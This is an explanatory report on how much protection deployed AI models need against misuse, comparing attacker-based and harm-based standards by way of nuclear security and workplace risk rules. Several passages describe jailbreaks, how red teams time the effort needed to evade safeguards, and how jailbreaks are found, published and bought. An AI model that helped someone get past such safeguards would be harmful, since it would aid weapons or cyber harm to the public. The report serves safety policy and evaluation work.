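# How Much Protection AI Models Need Against Unsophisticated Misuse by Unknown Users

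## What a protection level is and who counts as an unsophisticated misuser

Companies that release large language models to the public add safeguards, measures that keep a deployed model from helping with harmful acts. Safeguards matter most in a few fields where one person with good advice could hurt many others, chiefly biological and chemical weapons and attacks on computer systems. According to the International AI Safety Report (2026), a review by more than 100 experts led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, several companies released models with heightened safeguards in 2025 because their tests could not rule out that the models would meaningfully help novices develop biological weapons. The review also reports that at least 700 million people use leading AI systems every week.

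No safeguard stops every attempt at misuse, so a developer whose model could help a beginner do serious harm must decide before release how good the safeguards need to be. The answer depends partly on whom they have to stop, and the developer knows almost nothing about most of its users.

### The basic terms

The Frontier Model Forum, an industry body of AI developers, sorts safeguards by function in an issue brief on biological misuse. Developers can filter dangerous material out of the training data so that the model never learns it, and they can train the model to refuse. They can run classifiers, which are separate programs that screen what users send and what the model answers, and watch accounts for suspicious patterns over time. They can also restrict who gets access. Each measure has limits. Filtering also removes knowledge that vaccine researchers need. Refusal training changes how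 the model responds but doesn't remove the underlying ability. Classifiers block some legitimate science. Identity checks put off honest users, and someone with a stolen identity may still pass. Developers usually combine several of these measures, so their strength has to be judged together.

A jailbreak is a way of prompting a model that gets past its safeguards. A universal jailbreak is one reusable method that gets a model to answer most harmful questions in a field. *An Example Safety Case for Safeguards Against Misuse* (Clymer, Weinbaum and colleagues, 2025) defines the term more narrowly, as a method that gets the same response to any question that unrestricted access would give, with no more than trivial effort from the user. (A safety case is a structured argument, with evidence, that a system is safe enough in a given setting.) By that standard, a method that works on nine questions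 in ten is not universal, although it may be enough for someone who wants to build a weapon. Anthropic, the developer of the Claude models, has a draft scale for rating cybersecurity jailbreaks that sets no such cut-off and instead scores how broadly each jailbreak works.

Uplift is how much using the model increases an actor's chance of causing harm. It is measured against a baseline, such as a search engine or an older model, and the choice of baseline can change the result considerably. Residual risk is the risk that remains once the safeguards are in place. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026), the company's voluntary framework for catastrophic risks, commits it to analysing this "leftover risk" for each kind of threat in regular public reports.

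### Three thresholds

Discussions of dangerous AI involve at least three thresholds, though they often refer to "the threshold" as if there were only one. A developer can be clear about one of them while leaving the others vague.

A capability threshold is a level of model ability at which stronger safeguards become necessary. Anthropic presents its policy as a table of capability thresholds and the protective measures each one calls for. OpenAI's *Preparedness Framework* (2025) has two such thresholds in each field it tracks. A model that reaches "High" must have safeguards before release, and one that reaches "Critical" must also have them during development. Google DeepMind long used a single tier of "critical capability levels" for misuse, but in April 2026 it added a lower tier of tracked levels. Frontier Risk's *Google DeepMind's Frontier Safety Framework v3.1* explains that these trigger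 assessment and mitigation once a risk becomes significant but before it becomes critical. All these thresholds determine when a model needs protection, but not how much protection is enough.

A harm limit is the largest amount of expected added harm that the developer, or society, accepts, where "expected" means weighted by probability. Clymer and colleagues write it as T and leave the unit open, suggesting deaths per year or financial damage. Suppose, for illustration, that T is one death a year and that the only event considered would kill a thousand people. The model may then add at most a one-in-a-thousand chance of that event each year.

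OpenAI has published figures for how large a harmful event must be before it counts. Its *Preparedness Framework* defines severe harm as the death or grave injury of thousands of people, or economic damage in the hundreds of billions of dollars. The corresponding figures in its *Frontier Governance Framework*, a later document written to meet legal duties, are more than 50 deaths or $1 billion of damage from a single incident. These figures do not limit expected harm, because they do not set how probable such an event may be, so "50 deaths" is not the amount of harm that OpenAI is prepared to accept.

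The protection level is how much misuse the safeguards together prevent. It is what a developer builds and can test. In principle, it follows from the model's capability and the harm limit, since a more capable model needs a higher protection level to stay under the same limit.

Models with the same underlying ability can have different safeguards, as an OpenAI release of October 2026 shows. GPT-Rosalind-6, a model for biology and drug development, has exactly the same weights (the learned numbers that determine how a model works) as the company's general model, GPT-6 Astra, according to Infobae's *OpenAI lanzó una IA para biología que responde más consultas de riesgo* (2026). OpenAI changed what the model will answer and limited its use to organisations it has approved, while the public gets Astra. On a set of questions about biological risk, Rosalind refused 9.4% and Astra 29.2%. Rosalind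 answered 78.3% correctly and Astra 63.3%, presumably because Astra refused more, since the weights are identical. To estimate the ability that safety training might be hiding, OpenAI also scored Rosalind with each refusal counted as a correct answer. The result was 85.0%, above the 80% that the company takes as a sign of High capability.

It is hard to tell from these figures whether Rosalind's overall protection is weaker than Astra's. Rosalind refuses less often, but a stranger without institutional backing cannot get an account. A refusal rate measures only one layer of protection, so it can't establish the overall level by itself.

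### Coverage, evasion cost and time to repair

We can break a protection level into three parts: what the safeguards cover, how hard they are to evade, and how fast the developer repairs them when they fail. A block of flats with an excellent lock on every door and one master key is strong on the first two parts and very weak on the third. Every door is covered and the locks take skill to pick, but if someone copies the master key, the flats won't all be secure again until a locksmith has changed every lock, which could take weeks.

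**Coverage** depends on what a developer chooses to block as well as what it is able to block. For its model Claude Fable 5, Anthropic divides cybersecurity requests into four groups. The classifiers should block everything in the worst group, which includes ransomware and the sabotage of power or water systems. For now, they should also block a second group, which includes penetration testing (authorised attempts to break into a client's systems), because Anthropic does not yet have a good way to limit these activities to people with permission. Most low-risk requests, the third group, get through, although the company blocks a large fraction of them as a safety margin. Ordinary defensive work, the fourth group, should pass freely. These classifiers do not cover fraud and scams without a technical component. Anthropic has separate classifiers for some of the excluded topics and does not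 regard others as harmful, but even a safeguard that is hard to evade does nothing against a harm it does not cover. Wider coverage also blocks more honest requests, which Anthropic accepts in making the safety margin larger for Fable 5 than for earlier models.

**Evasion cost** is the time, money and skill an actor must spend to get harmful help despite the safeguards. A single number rarely describes it well. In the procedure that Clymer and colleagues propose, the developer hires a red team, people paid to attack its safeguards, and gives them a set of harmful requests chosen by experts to represent a path to harm. The developer records how long each member spends trying to get the requests answered. A grader scores every answer from 0, for no help, to 1, for an answer as useful as the model would give with no safeguards. The result for each person is a curve of help obtained against time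 spent. Account bans would interrupt the work, so the developer does not enforce them in the main test and instead adds the time a second team needed to get around a ban. The developer later uses these curves to estimate risk. Even on their own, they are more informative than a pass or fail result, because they distinguish a safeguard that yields one answer after an hour and nothing more for a month from one that yields everything after a week.

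Finding a jailbreak and using one take separate effort, and someone else may do the finding. Anthropic's draft scale rates the two separately. "Discoverability" is how easily an attacker can obtain the technique, and "ease of weaponization" is how little effort it takes to turn a known technique into a working attack. A technique that took a specialist months to find, and that a trusted researcher keeps confidential, scores zero for discoverability, but it gets the full score once it is public. Everyone except the original finder can then evade the same safeguards with much less effort.

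**Time to repair** determines how long that lasts. The hypothetical developer in the safety case by Clymer and colleagues retrains its model and classifiers every 24 hours on newly discovered jailbreaks, and allows itself one month to correct the whole deployment if its estimate of risk starts rising towards T. The paper describes the month as an arbitrary stand-in for however long a real company would need. When a harmful project takes many weeks, daily repair can make up for safeguards that take only fairly modest effort to evade, because the misuser would have to keep finding new jailbreaks. But repair works only for jailbreaks the developer learns about, and it can't take back answers the model has already given, so a 24-hour cycle is slow if the dangerous part of the help takes only an afternoon.

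### How developers define a novice

Three published definitions give an idea of whom developers and researchers have in mind.

Anthropic's first threshold for chemical and biological weapons covers models that can significantly help "individuals or groups with basic technical backgrounds (e.g., undergraduate STEM degrees)" make or obtain such weapons and use them. Its next threshold concerns well-resourced teams, such as a programme with millions of dollars and support from recent PhDs of leading universities.

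OpenAI defines a "novice" as "anyone with a basic relevant technical background". A model reaches High in biology and chemistry if it gives such people meaningful help towards creating known threats, compared with unlimited access to the tools of 2021. This wording dates from April 2025, and OpenAI repeats it in the *Frontier Governance Framework*. The definition may change, because OpenAI announced in *Pacing model development in an era of cyber-critical capabilities* (August 2026) that it would develop the *Preparedness Framework* further. It also varies by field. OpenAI defines the High threshold for cybersecurity entirely by what the model can do, without mentioning novices, and the matching tier in the *Frontier Governance Framework* refers to "small organizations".

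Clymer and colleagues give the most exact definition. They define a novice as a "lone wolf", an individual with little or no experience in the field of harm and less than $30,000 to spend. They count an effort as a misuse attempt only if the novice spends more than two weeks trying to cause large-scale harm.

| Definition | Skill in the field of harm | Skill with language models | Money | Time | Number of people |
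|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Anthropic, first chemical and biological threshold | Basic technical background, such as an undergraduate science degree | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | Individuals or groups |
| OpenAI, High threshold in biology and chemistry | Basic relevant technical background | Not stated | Not stated | Not stated | "Anyone" |
| Clymer and colleagues | Little or none | Not stated | Under $30,000 | More than two weeks | One |

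According to the *Gemini 3 Pro FSF Report*, Google started by identifying scenarios in which the model could plausibly give threat actors enough uplift to cause "additional expected harm at a severe scale". It then estimated the harm for the actor relevant to each scenario. Google describes these estimates as highly uncertain for lack of historical data.

The definitions differ more than their shared vocabulary suggests. A biology graduate counts as a novice under OpenAI's and Anthropic's definitions but probably has too much relevant experience for the one in Clymer and colleagues' safety case. A history graduate with $10,000 clearly fits the safety case's definition but falls below the other two if they are read literally. Four friends with $200,000 between them and no doctorates exceed the safety case's limits on group size and money but fall far short of Anthropic's example of a well-resourced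 team.

Some of these differences are reasonable because the definitions serve different purposes. OpenAI and Anthropic use theirs to decide when a model has become dangerous enough to need stronger safeguards. For that purpose, it is more cautious to assume a person with some training, since the model then has less to supply and reaches the threshold sooner. Clymer and colleagues use theirs to estimate how many people might attempt misuse and how likely they are to succeed, so they need to specify a budget and a length of time. Problems arise when someone applies a definition made for one purpose to another. "Novice" in a capability threshold describes the people the model could help, which does not imply that safeguards need only withstand novices.

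### Sophistication has several parts

The blank column is the most important part of the table because none of the three definitions specifies how skilled the person is at using a language model, the skill most directly relevant to evading a safeguard. Anthropic's draft scale for jailbreaks separates expertise in the field of harm, which it covers under uplift, from expertise with language models, which it covers under ease of weaponization. The company notes that a finding can be "high on one axis and low on the other", and a person can likewise have much of one kind of expertise and little of the other.

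Clymer and colleagues deal with the gap by assuming that red-team members are, on average, more competent than individual novices and have comparable resources and good incentives. If that holds, the effort the red team needs to evade the safeguards is a cautious estimate of the effort novices would need. Developers rely on a similar idea when they run bug bounties, which pay outsiders for jailbreaks. Anthropic wrote in February 2026 that it might one day have to stop people more sophisticated than a bounty can imitate, and it set out to build an internal method at least as good as all its bounty participants together. Anthropic's *Frontier Safety Roadmap Updates* (2026) reports that, by the company's own assessment, it reached this goal in October with an automated system, which it compared with bounties on its biological weapons classifiers. Any test of this kind supports conclusions only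 about attackers no better than the testers.

Money, patience and numbers can each partly replace skill. A novice with money can buy a jailbreak, so the hypothetical developer in the safety case searches black markets and buys any jailbreak that costs less than a novice might conceivably pay. A patient novice can keep trying after more failed attempts. People in a group can pool what they know, and a large population of individuals acting separately will include a few who are unusually skilled or lucky. Clymer and colleagues expect the effectiveness of safeguards to change after release as the pool of adversaries grows, so their developer keeps testing.

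The definitions may classify a hypothetical skilled jailbreaker who knows no biology differently. Clymer and colleagues would class him as a novice if his savings are small enough, even though he may evade the safeguards in a fraction of the time a typical novice needs. Under Anthropic's wording, a computer science degree might give him a basic technical background, while OpenAI's word "relevant" seems to exclude him. The safeguards may do little to stop him. His ignorance of biology is the public's main protection, because he needs the model's help throughout the project and cannot tell a good answer from a bad one. That protection weakens as models become more capable.

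The second is a trained biologist who has never tried to evade a safeguard. She fits Anthropic's and OpenAI's definitions if she has an undergraduate degree, but neither very well if she has a doctorate and years of laboratory experience. She is then no longer a novice, and OpenAI's Critical threshold covers experts only when the model helps them develop something new, so neither description covers an expert who wants help with a known threat. Clymer and colleagues exclude her from the start. Their safety case therefore needs a separate claim, supported by other evidence, that the model poses no risk of the relevant kind except by helping novices. A refusal may well stop her. But she needs fewer answers than the jailbreaker and can correct the mistakes in them, so a safeguard that lets through a small share of requests could fail to stop her even if it stops him.

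A safeguard could thus stop each of them for a different reason, but neither reason applies if they work together. Even if they never meet, she gains the skill she lacked if he publishes his method, as does every other biologist who reads it, until the developer finds and fixes the flaw.

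## Matching the attacker or preventing the harm

A developer has to expect its users to include both the jailbreaker who knows no biology and the biologist who has never evaded a safeguard. It could use threat matching, which means deciding which attackers its safeguards must stop and then testing whether they do. Or it could use a harm-based standard, which means estimating how much harm all its users would do with the model's help and strengthening the safeguards until the total is small enough. The same model with the same users can pass under one approach and fail under the other.

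### The two rules

To use threat matching, a developer picks a class of attackers, A, and a ceiling, c, on their chance of success. The safeguards are strong enough if, for every attacker in A,

chance of success ≤ c

The rule ignores everyone outside A. It also ignores how many people A contains and how much damage one success would do.

For a harm-based standard, the developer sorts all possible misusers into kinds. For each kind it estimates n, the number of people who will try in a year, and q, the amount by which the model raises each person's chance of success above the baseline. It also estimates D, the damage from one success. The safeguards are strong enough if the sum over all kinds stays within the harm limit:

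n₁q₁D₁ + n₂q₂D₂ + n₃q₃D₃ + … ≤ T

Choosing T is a separate problem. Under this rule, one person's chance counts only as part of the total, so a developer could leave a single expert almost unhindered if everyone else added very little to it.

In their safety case, Clymer and colleagues apply the harm-based rule only to novices. They multiply the expected number of attempts by novices each year by the average chance of success and the expected damage from a successful attempt. They do this for a world with the model and a world without it, and the difference has to stay below T. The calculation excludes experts, organised groups and states, which the safety case rules out by a separate claim.

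"Success" can mean getting past a model's safeguards or going on to cause the damage. A red team can measure how often people get past the safeguards, but nobody can run a trial of how often they would then kill anyone. Developers who use threat matching usually test whether attackers get past the safeguards, while the harm-based calculation requires the probability that they cause the damage. In the examples below, success means causing the damage unless the text says otherwise.

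### The design basis threat

Threat matching has a long history in nuclear security. The attacker a plant must be able to resist is called its design basis threat, by analogy with the floods and earthquakes that engineers plan for. The Nuclear Regulatory Commission (NRC), which licenses American reactors, says the concept has been part of its rules since 1979. The International Atomic Energy Agency (IAEA) added it to its physical protection recommendations in 1999, according to its *Development, Use and Maintenance of Threat Assessment and Design Basis Threat* (2016).

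The American definition, in *§ 73.1 Purpose and scope* of the Code of Federal Regulations, describes the attackers and their equipment. They are well trained, willing to kill or die, armed with automatic weapons and possibly helped by an insider at the plant. They may attack in several groups at once, and the operator must also plan for vehicle bombs and cyber attacks. The public text does not give the number of attackers or a value for c. The NRC has said that operators must defend against these threats "with high assurance", and its recent documents use "reasonable assurance", but neither phrase specifies a probability.

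The fullest account of how to choose which attacker to defend against is the IAEA's *National Nuclear Security Threat Assessment, Design Basis Threats and Representative Threat Statements*, a 2021 guide for governments. A state first identifies the targets where a malicious act could have radiological consequences it considers unacceptable. It then reviews the adversaries known from intelligence, police work and past incidents, and may drop those who could not cause such consequences. In judging this, the state ignores the plant's existing guards and fences, because the operator might later remove them if the design basis threat did not require them. The state may also drop adversaries who seem to have neither the motive nor the intention to cause such consequences.

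Officials merge the remaining adversaries into a few types. Each type must be a believable combination of traits, which rules out an enemy with the worst features of every group. Officials then adjust the types for policy, usually assuming a stronger attacker out of caution, though they may assume a weaker one to limit costs. The operator uses the finished description to work out how such an attacker might strike its own site, and then designs the defences.

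The IAEA also gives the state the main responsibility for defending against attackers above some level of capability, since a plant operator can't be expected to repel an army. The design basis threat therefore sets the limit of the operator's duty, as well as reflecting how strong an attacker the state considers likely.

The approach lets the operator choose how to meet the objective. NRC's *Modernizing Security Requirements* (2026), a proposed rule published in June, would keep the design basis threat as the objective but drop many detailed instructions. For example, each operator would work out how many armed responders it needs, instead of having to keep at least ten at each site.

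### Attacker classes for model weights

AI developers have borrowed the method mainly to protect model weights from theft. A thief with the weights can run the model on their own computers, outside the developer's monitoring and safeguards. RAND, an American research institute, has defined security levels for weights, each matched to a class of attacker that the developer should keep out. In its current policy, Anthropic recommends that the industry adopt security "roughly in line with RAND SL4", the fourth level, for models that could stand in for the rare experts needed to develop new chemical or biological weapons. It adds that the right level depends on the strongest plausible attackers who are not bound by a credible safety regime of their own.

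Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025), published when the company released Claude Opus 4, reprints a more detailed list from an earlier version of its policy. That version required the model's weights to be highly protected against most attackers, including activist hackers, organised criminals, terrorist organisations, corporate spies and states that use broad, untargeted methods. It excluded state programmes that single out the company and about ten non-state groups with the resources of a state.

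Anthropic left out the strongest attackers because it expected further testing to confirm that the model would not meaningfully increase their ability to do harm. The threat-matching standard therefore relies on a harm-based argument to decide which attackers to exclude. That argument is sound for what these attackers would do themselves, but it doesn't address the possibility that a state steals the weights and then passes them on, or loses them, to people whom the model would help a great deal.

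For misuse through Anthropic's own products, the same version of the policy instead required red-teaming to show that attackers with realistic resources were highly unlikely to consistently get information that "greatly increases their ability to cause catastrophic harm relative to other available tools". This standard describes the harm to prevent, but a developer still needs an attacker in mind to apply it, because the result depends on whose resources count as realistic. The policy did not specify those resources.

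### The case for naming an attacker

One argument for threat matching is that developers can test it. A description of the attacker class tells them whom to hire to play the attacker and what to give them. Nuclear plants test their guards this way, with mock attacks. The NRC now proposes that each guard take part in a full exercise every three years instead of every year, but each plant would still hold at least one a year. For language models, red teams play the attacker. Developers have no comparable test for how many deaths would result from a year of misuse by the whole public.

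Such tests are less informative when c is small. To show with 95% confidence that a novice's chance of success is below one in a million, a developer would need about three million independent attempts without a single success, and nobody will run that many. Developers can instead measure how much time and skill evasion takes, and hire testers who are better than the attackers they expect. The harm-based standard has the same problem, because estimating q requires knowing how well the safeguards hold. It also requires estimates of the number of attackers and the damage.

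Threat matching also gives engineers a definite target. They can design against four people with $50,000 and two months, whereas a limit of one expected death a year does not specify what to build. The IAEA similarly says that a design basis threat lets an operator fit its defences to a particular site and makes clear what the operator is responsible for.

Attackers change, and the same guide warns that systems built "only for currently known threats might not be effective against future threats". It recommends reviewing the threat regularly, for instance every 12 to 18 months, and acting sooner when a new capability appears. It also suggests that states consider designing new facilities for a stronger attacker than the current assessment indicates, since later upgrades are expensive. These measures suit language models less well, because an armed group needs time to recruit and train, whereas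 a novice can gain the skill he lacks as soon as someone publishes a jailbreak. A developer could still use threat matching, but it would have to update its assessment of novices about as fast as it repairs its safeguards.

Supporters can also point out that threat matching needs no estimate of damage. Clymer and colleagues call their own calculation a toy model with highly uncertain parameters, including the expected damage of a successful attack. A developer can require that no one with an undergraduate degree get useful help with a biological weapon without first estimating whether the weapon would kill fifty people or fifty thousand.

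This is only partly true, because someone has already used an estimate of damage to decide that biological weapons deserve such a rule and ordinary fraud doesn't. The IAEA's procedure also starts with unacceptable consequences and then considers attackers. Still, the estimate can be much rougher than the one a harm-based calculation needs. It is easier to agree that an epidemic would be catastrophic than to say whether it would kill a thousand people or a hundred thousand, and that difference changes the harm-based result by a factor of a hundred. Threat matching does reduce what a developer has to know, but if the original rough estimate was wrong, the test won't reveal it.

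### Ten thousand novices and ten skilled actors

Suppose that 10,000 novices try to misuse a model in a given year, and that the model gives each of them a one-in-a-million chance of success that they would not otherwise have. Ten skilled actors also try, and it gives each of them a one-in-a-thousand chance. The numbers are invented, but they make the calculation easy:

| Kind of attacker | Number who try in a year | Added chance of success for each | Expected successes a year |
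|---|---|---|---|
| Novices | 10,000 | 1 in 1,000,000 | 0.01 |
| Skilled actors | 10 | 1 in 1,000 | 0.01 |
| Both | 10,010 | | 0.02 |

The total of 0.02 means one success about every fifty years. If the developer matches its safeguards to novices and they stop every novice, one success every hundred years remains. The safeguards would then fully meet their standard but leave half the expected harm in place.

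If each success killed a thousand people, the expected harm would be 20 deaths a year before the improvement and 10 afterwards. With a harm limit of one death a year, the expected harm would still be ten times the limit.

Widening the class to include the skilled actors is not enough, because a ceiling on each person's chance does not limit the total expected deaths unless the developer also knows how many people there are. Suppose the developer holds everyone in the wider class to a ceiling of one in a million. The skilled actors then contribute almost nothing, but the novices, who met this ceiling from the start, still account for 10 expected deaths a year.

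A defender of threat matching could fairly object that safeguards against novices also hinder skilled actors, since whatever takes a novice months to evade will probably take a skilled actor at least a few days. How much they hinder skilled actors depends on the safeguard. Identity checks might stop an amateur but barely delay a group that can buy stolen documents, while a classifier that works equally well on every wording of a request would hinder both. A developer with a standard matched to novices has no reason to measure how well its safeguards work against skilled actors.

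### The case for counting harm

The example assumes that harm matters equally whoever causes it. An epidemic is just as deadly if a skilled person started it. The natural objection is that it seems unfair to hold a developer responsible for the world's most capable criminals and states, when a plant operator does not have to defeat an army.

A harm-based standard already answers much of this objection, because it counts only the harm that the model adds, not what a state could do without it. Moreover, in nuclear security the state formally takes responsibility for attackers the operator cannot handle, and the IAEA expects it to have a contingency plan for them. A developer that leaves skilled misusers to the government would need to know that the government has accepted the task, and the government would need some way to learn what those people are asking the model. Without such an arrangement,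 no one accounts for the harm from skilled misusers.

Supporters of the harm-based standard also hold that the number of potential attackers and their motives should count. Ten people who want to cause an epidemic are less dangerous than ten thousand with the same ability, and a capable person with no wish to harm anyone is hardly dangerous at all. Few would deny this, but hardly anyone knows how many people want to cause such harm, and a developer eager to release its model can choose a low estimate. A standard that depends on this guess could easily be used to justify whatever safeguards already exist.

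This is the most serious practical objection to harm-based standards, and supporters of those standards can answer only part of it. A developer that protects only against novices is also guessing at the numbers and motives of everyone else, and that guess is harder to challenge because it is never stated as a number. If the developer writes down that it expects ten skilled attempts a year, a critic can change the ten to a hundred and see whether the model still passes. Threat matching can be more open than it often is, though. The IAEA wants states to document why they excluded each adversary and to reconsider the decision when new information arrives. Better calculations won't settle what a developer should do when the plausible numbers span several orders of magnitude.

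Finally, more capable models should have stronger protection. The harm-based sum builds this in, because a more capable model has a larger q for at least some kinds of attacker, so the developer must strengthen its safeguards to stay within T. Under threat matching, the class and the ceiling can stay the same from one model to the next.

The class of attackers can change, however, and Anthropic widens it as capability grows. At its first chemical and biological threshold, it recommends that developers show that individuals and relatively small teams will not become significantly more likely to cause a catastrophe. For models that could automate the work of large, top-tier research teams in fields such as weapons development and AI itself, the recommendation extends to any user or team, including those backed by the most powerful states. This does adjust the class to capability, but only in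 steps, so a model just below a threshold gets the same class as a much weaker one. The developer also still needs some idea of harm to decide where to set the thresholds.

### Three hard cases

**A strong attacker without a motive.** Imagine ten state laboratories that could each use the model to gain a one-in-ten chance of causing a catastrophe, but none of them wants to. Under threat matching, a developer that includes them in the class may need safeguards so strict that many honest scientists lose access, while a developer that leaves them out has no protection if one of them later decides to cause a catastrophe.

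The IAEA allows states to leave out adversaries of this kind but advises caution when the only reason is a supposed lack of motive or intention. It asks whether the evidence about motive is good enough. It also suggests considering a design basis threat even for less dangerous materials when a highly capable group's intentions are unknown.

In the harm-based sum, motive can be a matter of degree. If each laboratory has a one-in-a-thousand chance of making an attempt in a given year, the ten together contribute 10 × 0.001 × 0.1, or 0.001 expected successes, a tenth of what the 10,000 novices contribute. If the chance is one in a hundred, the laboratories contribute as much as the novices do. The harm-based standard handles the case better in principle, but the result depends almost entirely on the chance of an attempt, which even an intelligence service would struggle to estimate.

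**A weak attacker with a very capable model.** Suppose a novice has a one-in-a-thousand chance of getting past a model's safeguards. If he gets past an older model's safeguards, he has a one-in-a-thousand chance of causing the harm, so his overall chance is one in a million. A newer model has equally good safeguards but gives far better help, so if he gets past them, he has a one-in-ten chance of causing the harm. His overall chance is then one in 10,000. If 10,000 such novices try each year, the expected number of successes rises from 0.01 to 1 a year.

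A red team that measured only how hard the safeguards are to evade would report the same result for both models, so threat matching works here only if success means causing the harm rather than getting past the safeguards. By that definition, one in 10,000 is well above any ceiling that the old model only just met. But the developer then has to estimate uplift as well as run a red team, which loses much of the simplicity that made threat matching attractive.

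The case also casts doubt on the idea of a fixed attacker class. A design basis threat includes the attackers' tools as well as their skills, and a capable model is a tool that supplies skill. A novice who gets past the model's safeguards may effectively no longer be a novice.

If every harmful answer a model can give is equally easy to find with a search engine, q is zero for every kind of attacker. The number of attackers and the damage they could do then don't affect the sum, so the harm-based standard calls for no safeguards. Read literally, threat matching could still require them, because novices can easily get past weak safeguards even when those safeguards protect nothing of value. Honest users would then lose some answers without any gain in safety.

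In practice, developers avoid this result by using capability thresholds to decide whether the attacker test applies. Anthropic introduced its stronger protections for Claude Opus 4 as a precaution, before it had determined that the model needed them, and said it might remove them if the model was below the threshold. It also said the protections were not meant to block single pieces of commonly available information. Most of the help that worried its experts involved long processes and repeated interactions.

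The NRC proposes a similar exemption for nuclear plants. It would relax some personnel requirements for operators who could show that attackers have no achievable "target set", meaning a group of components they could disable to cause the feared damage. Operators could not rely on guards, alarms or staff actions to show this. A language model would meet the corresponding condition if it lacked the dangerous ability altogether. A model that has the ability but refuses to use it would not qualify, because its harmlessness would depend on the safeguards that the developer proposed to relax.

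Even so, the claim that an answer "adds nothing" has to be true for each kind of attacker. An answer may be worthless to a biologist who already knows it but valuable to a novice who would never have found it. Other answers may be useful only to experts, because novices can't apply them.

### Whether the two approaches converge

A developer could do a harm analysis first and use it to choose the attacker class. In the simplest version, A includes all N people who might try to misuse the model in a year, and no success does more damage than D. If each person's chance of success is at most T / (N × D), the total expected harm cannot exceed T. In the example above, this limit is about one in ten million for each of the 10,010 people. A model that passes this threat-matching test must also meet the harm-based standard.

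The developer may leave a group out of A only if the harm that group adds, together with everything else, stays within T. In the example, it could not leave out the ten skilled actors, because they alone account for 10 expected deaths a year when the limit is one. If the model added nothing to their abilities, the developer could leave them out. Anthropic used this reasoning to exclude the strongest attackers from its security standard. The reasoning is good as long as the developer checks that it holds for each new model.

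The approaches are therefore compatible, and the IAEA's procedure partly combines them. It begins with the consequences a state judges unacceptable and ends with a description of an attacker. A developer could do the same, using T instead of the state's judgement, and give its red team a class of attackers to imitate.

Even then, a common ceiling is stricter than the harm limit requires. In the example, a single skilled user with a one-in-10,000 chance would fail the test, although he adds only 0.1 expected deaths a year and the total might be well within the limit. Developers may accept this to keep the test simple, but honest users will get more refusals.

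The cost considerations in the IAEA's procedure create a difference in the other direction. If a state assumes a weaker attacker because a stronger defence would be too expensive, the remaining risk may be higher than the harm analysis alone would have allowed. That may be reasonable, but anyone who sees only the final description of the attacker can't tell how much the budget influenced it.

A larger problem is that the attacker class can become outdated, because it summarizes the harm analysis at the time it was done. If ten times as many people start trying to misuse a model, the ceiling has to fall to a tenth of its old value, but the red team's results will look the same. This matters less for a power station, because few groups have both the means and the will to attack one, and each has to reach the site or its computers. Leading AI systems have hundreds of millions of weekly users,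 and the number who would misuse them can change without anyone noticing.

Anthropic's industry recommendations come closer to combining the approaches than its older security standard did, because they name both a class of people and a harm that must not become significantly more likely. But "significantly" applies to what each person or team can do, and the recommendations include no step for adding up the increases. In the example, each novice's chance of causing a catastrophe rises by only one in a million, which is not significant, but the increases across ten thousand novices account for half the expected harm.

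## How much added harm is acceptable, and compared with what

A developer that bases its protection on the harm it wants to prevent has to choose a harm limit, which sets how large a harm must be to count and how often such a harm may happen. Since only added harm counts, the developer must also decide what to compare the model with. American lawmakers have given figures for the size of the harm but not for how often it may happen.

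### Serious harm in current rules

*California SB 53* (2025) defines "catastrophic risk" for developers of the most capable general-purpose models as a foreseeable and material risk that a model will "materially contribute" to the death or serious injury of more than 50 people, or to more than $1 billion in damage. A parallel definition in the state's whistleblower law, *Labor Code section 1107*, requires all this harm to arise from a single incident. It lists the kinds of incident that count, including expert-level assistance in creating or releasing a chemical, biological, radiological or nuclear weapon, and a cyberattack that the model carries out with no meaningful human oversight.

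The list clearly covers a novice who gets expert-level help with a biological weapon, but it may not cover one who directs a cyberattack while a model does the difficult parts, because a human is then overseeing the model.

The figure of 50 came late in both states. The California Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection gave the threshold as more than 100 people in an early analysis of the state's bill and more than 50 in a later one. New York's RAISE Act also started at 100, according to Davis Wright Tremaine's *New York Enacts RAISE Act for AI Transparency Amid Federal Preemption Debate* (2025). Governor Kathy Hochul signed amendments on March 27, 2026, according to AI Law Wiki's *New York RAISE Act Amendments (S 8828)*, and the two laws now share one definition. New York's law takes effect in January 2027. An incident that seriously injured 51 people and killed nobody would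 meet the definition, although lawyers often shorten it to "50 deaths".

The definition gives no figure for probability, which matters more than halving the number of victims. "Foreseeable and material" could describe a chance of one in ten or one in 100,000. Both states require large developers to publish a safety framework and reports on their models, and Morrison Foerster's *New York Amends the RAISE Act* describes these duties as identical. The definition sets no level of risk at which a developer must hold a model back.

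Developers can sign the European Union's Code of Practice for general-purpose AI (2025) to show that they comply with the EU's AI Act. The Code requires each signatory to write its own criteria for accepting risk. For every systemic risk it identifies, such as help with chemical or biological weapons, the developer must define measurable tiers based on what the model can do. At least one tier must lie beyond what the model has reached, and the developer must allow a safety margin for uncertainty. Using risk estimates to define the tiers is optional, so a developer could satisfy this part of the Code with capability thresholds and no limit on harm.

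Companies sometimes use "catastrophic" for much larger events than the American laws do, so two developers who both promise to prevent catastrophes may be promising very different things. Anthropic's *Responsible Scaling Policy Version 3.4* (2026) reserves the word for the most severe harms, such as threats to human existence, and leaves statutory definitions to separate compliance documents. Its threshold for novel weapons concerns events with consequences at least comparable to those of COVID-19, which has killed about seven million people by official counts, more than 100,000 times the death threshold in California's law.

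### How other fields set a limit

Safety regulators have long experience of limiting accidental deaths. British employers must keep risks as low as reasonably practicable, a principle engineers call ALARP. In *Edwards v National Coal Board*, a 1949 case about a miner's death, the Court of Appeal held that an employer could omit a precaution only if its cost was grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove. Employers must therefore take a precaution even if its cost slightly exceeds its benefit.

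The Health and Safety Executive, Britain's workplace safety regulator, set upper and lower limits on this duty in *Reducing Risks, Protecting People* (2001). It generally regards a yearly chance of death above 1 in 1,000 for a worker, or 1 in 10,000 for a member of the public, as intolerable. Below about 1 in a million, it usually requires no further reduction. Between those levels, the employer has to keep reducing the risk until the next measure would be grossly disproportionate to the risk it would remove.

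Limits of this kind protect each person but are of little use for judging disasters. In a city of ten million, an event that kills 1,000 people once in a thousand years adds only one in ten million to each resident's yearly chance of death, well below the level that concerns the British regulator. Almost any risk from misuse of a language model would pass such a test, because the risk is spread across so many possible victims.

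For disasters, regulators therefore relate the frequency of accidents to the number of deaths. On a graph known as an F–N curve, N is a number of deaths and F is the yearly frequency of accidents that kill at least that many people. The regulator draws a line that the risk has to stay below. The Health and Safety Executive's 2001 document gives one point on the graph for a major industrial site, where an accident that kills 50 or more people should not happen more often than once in 5,000 years. Dutch guidelines for hazardous sites use a line on which an accident with ten times as many deaths must be a hundred times rarer.

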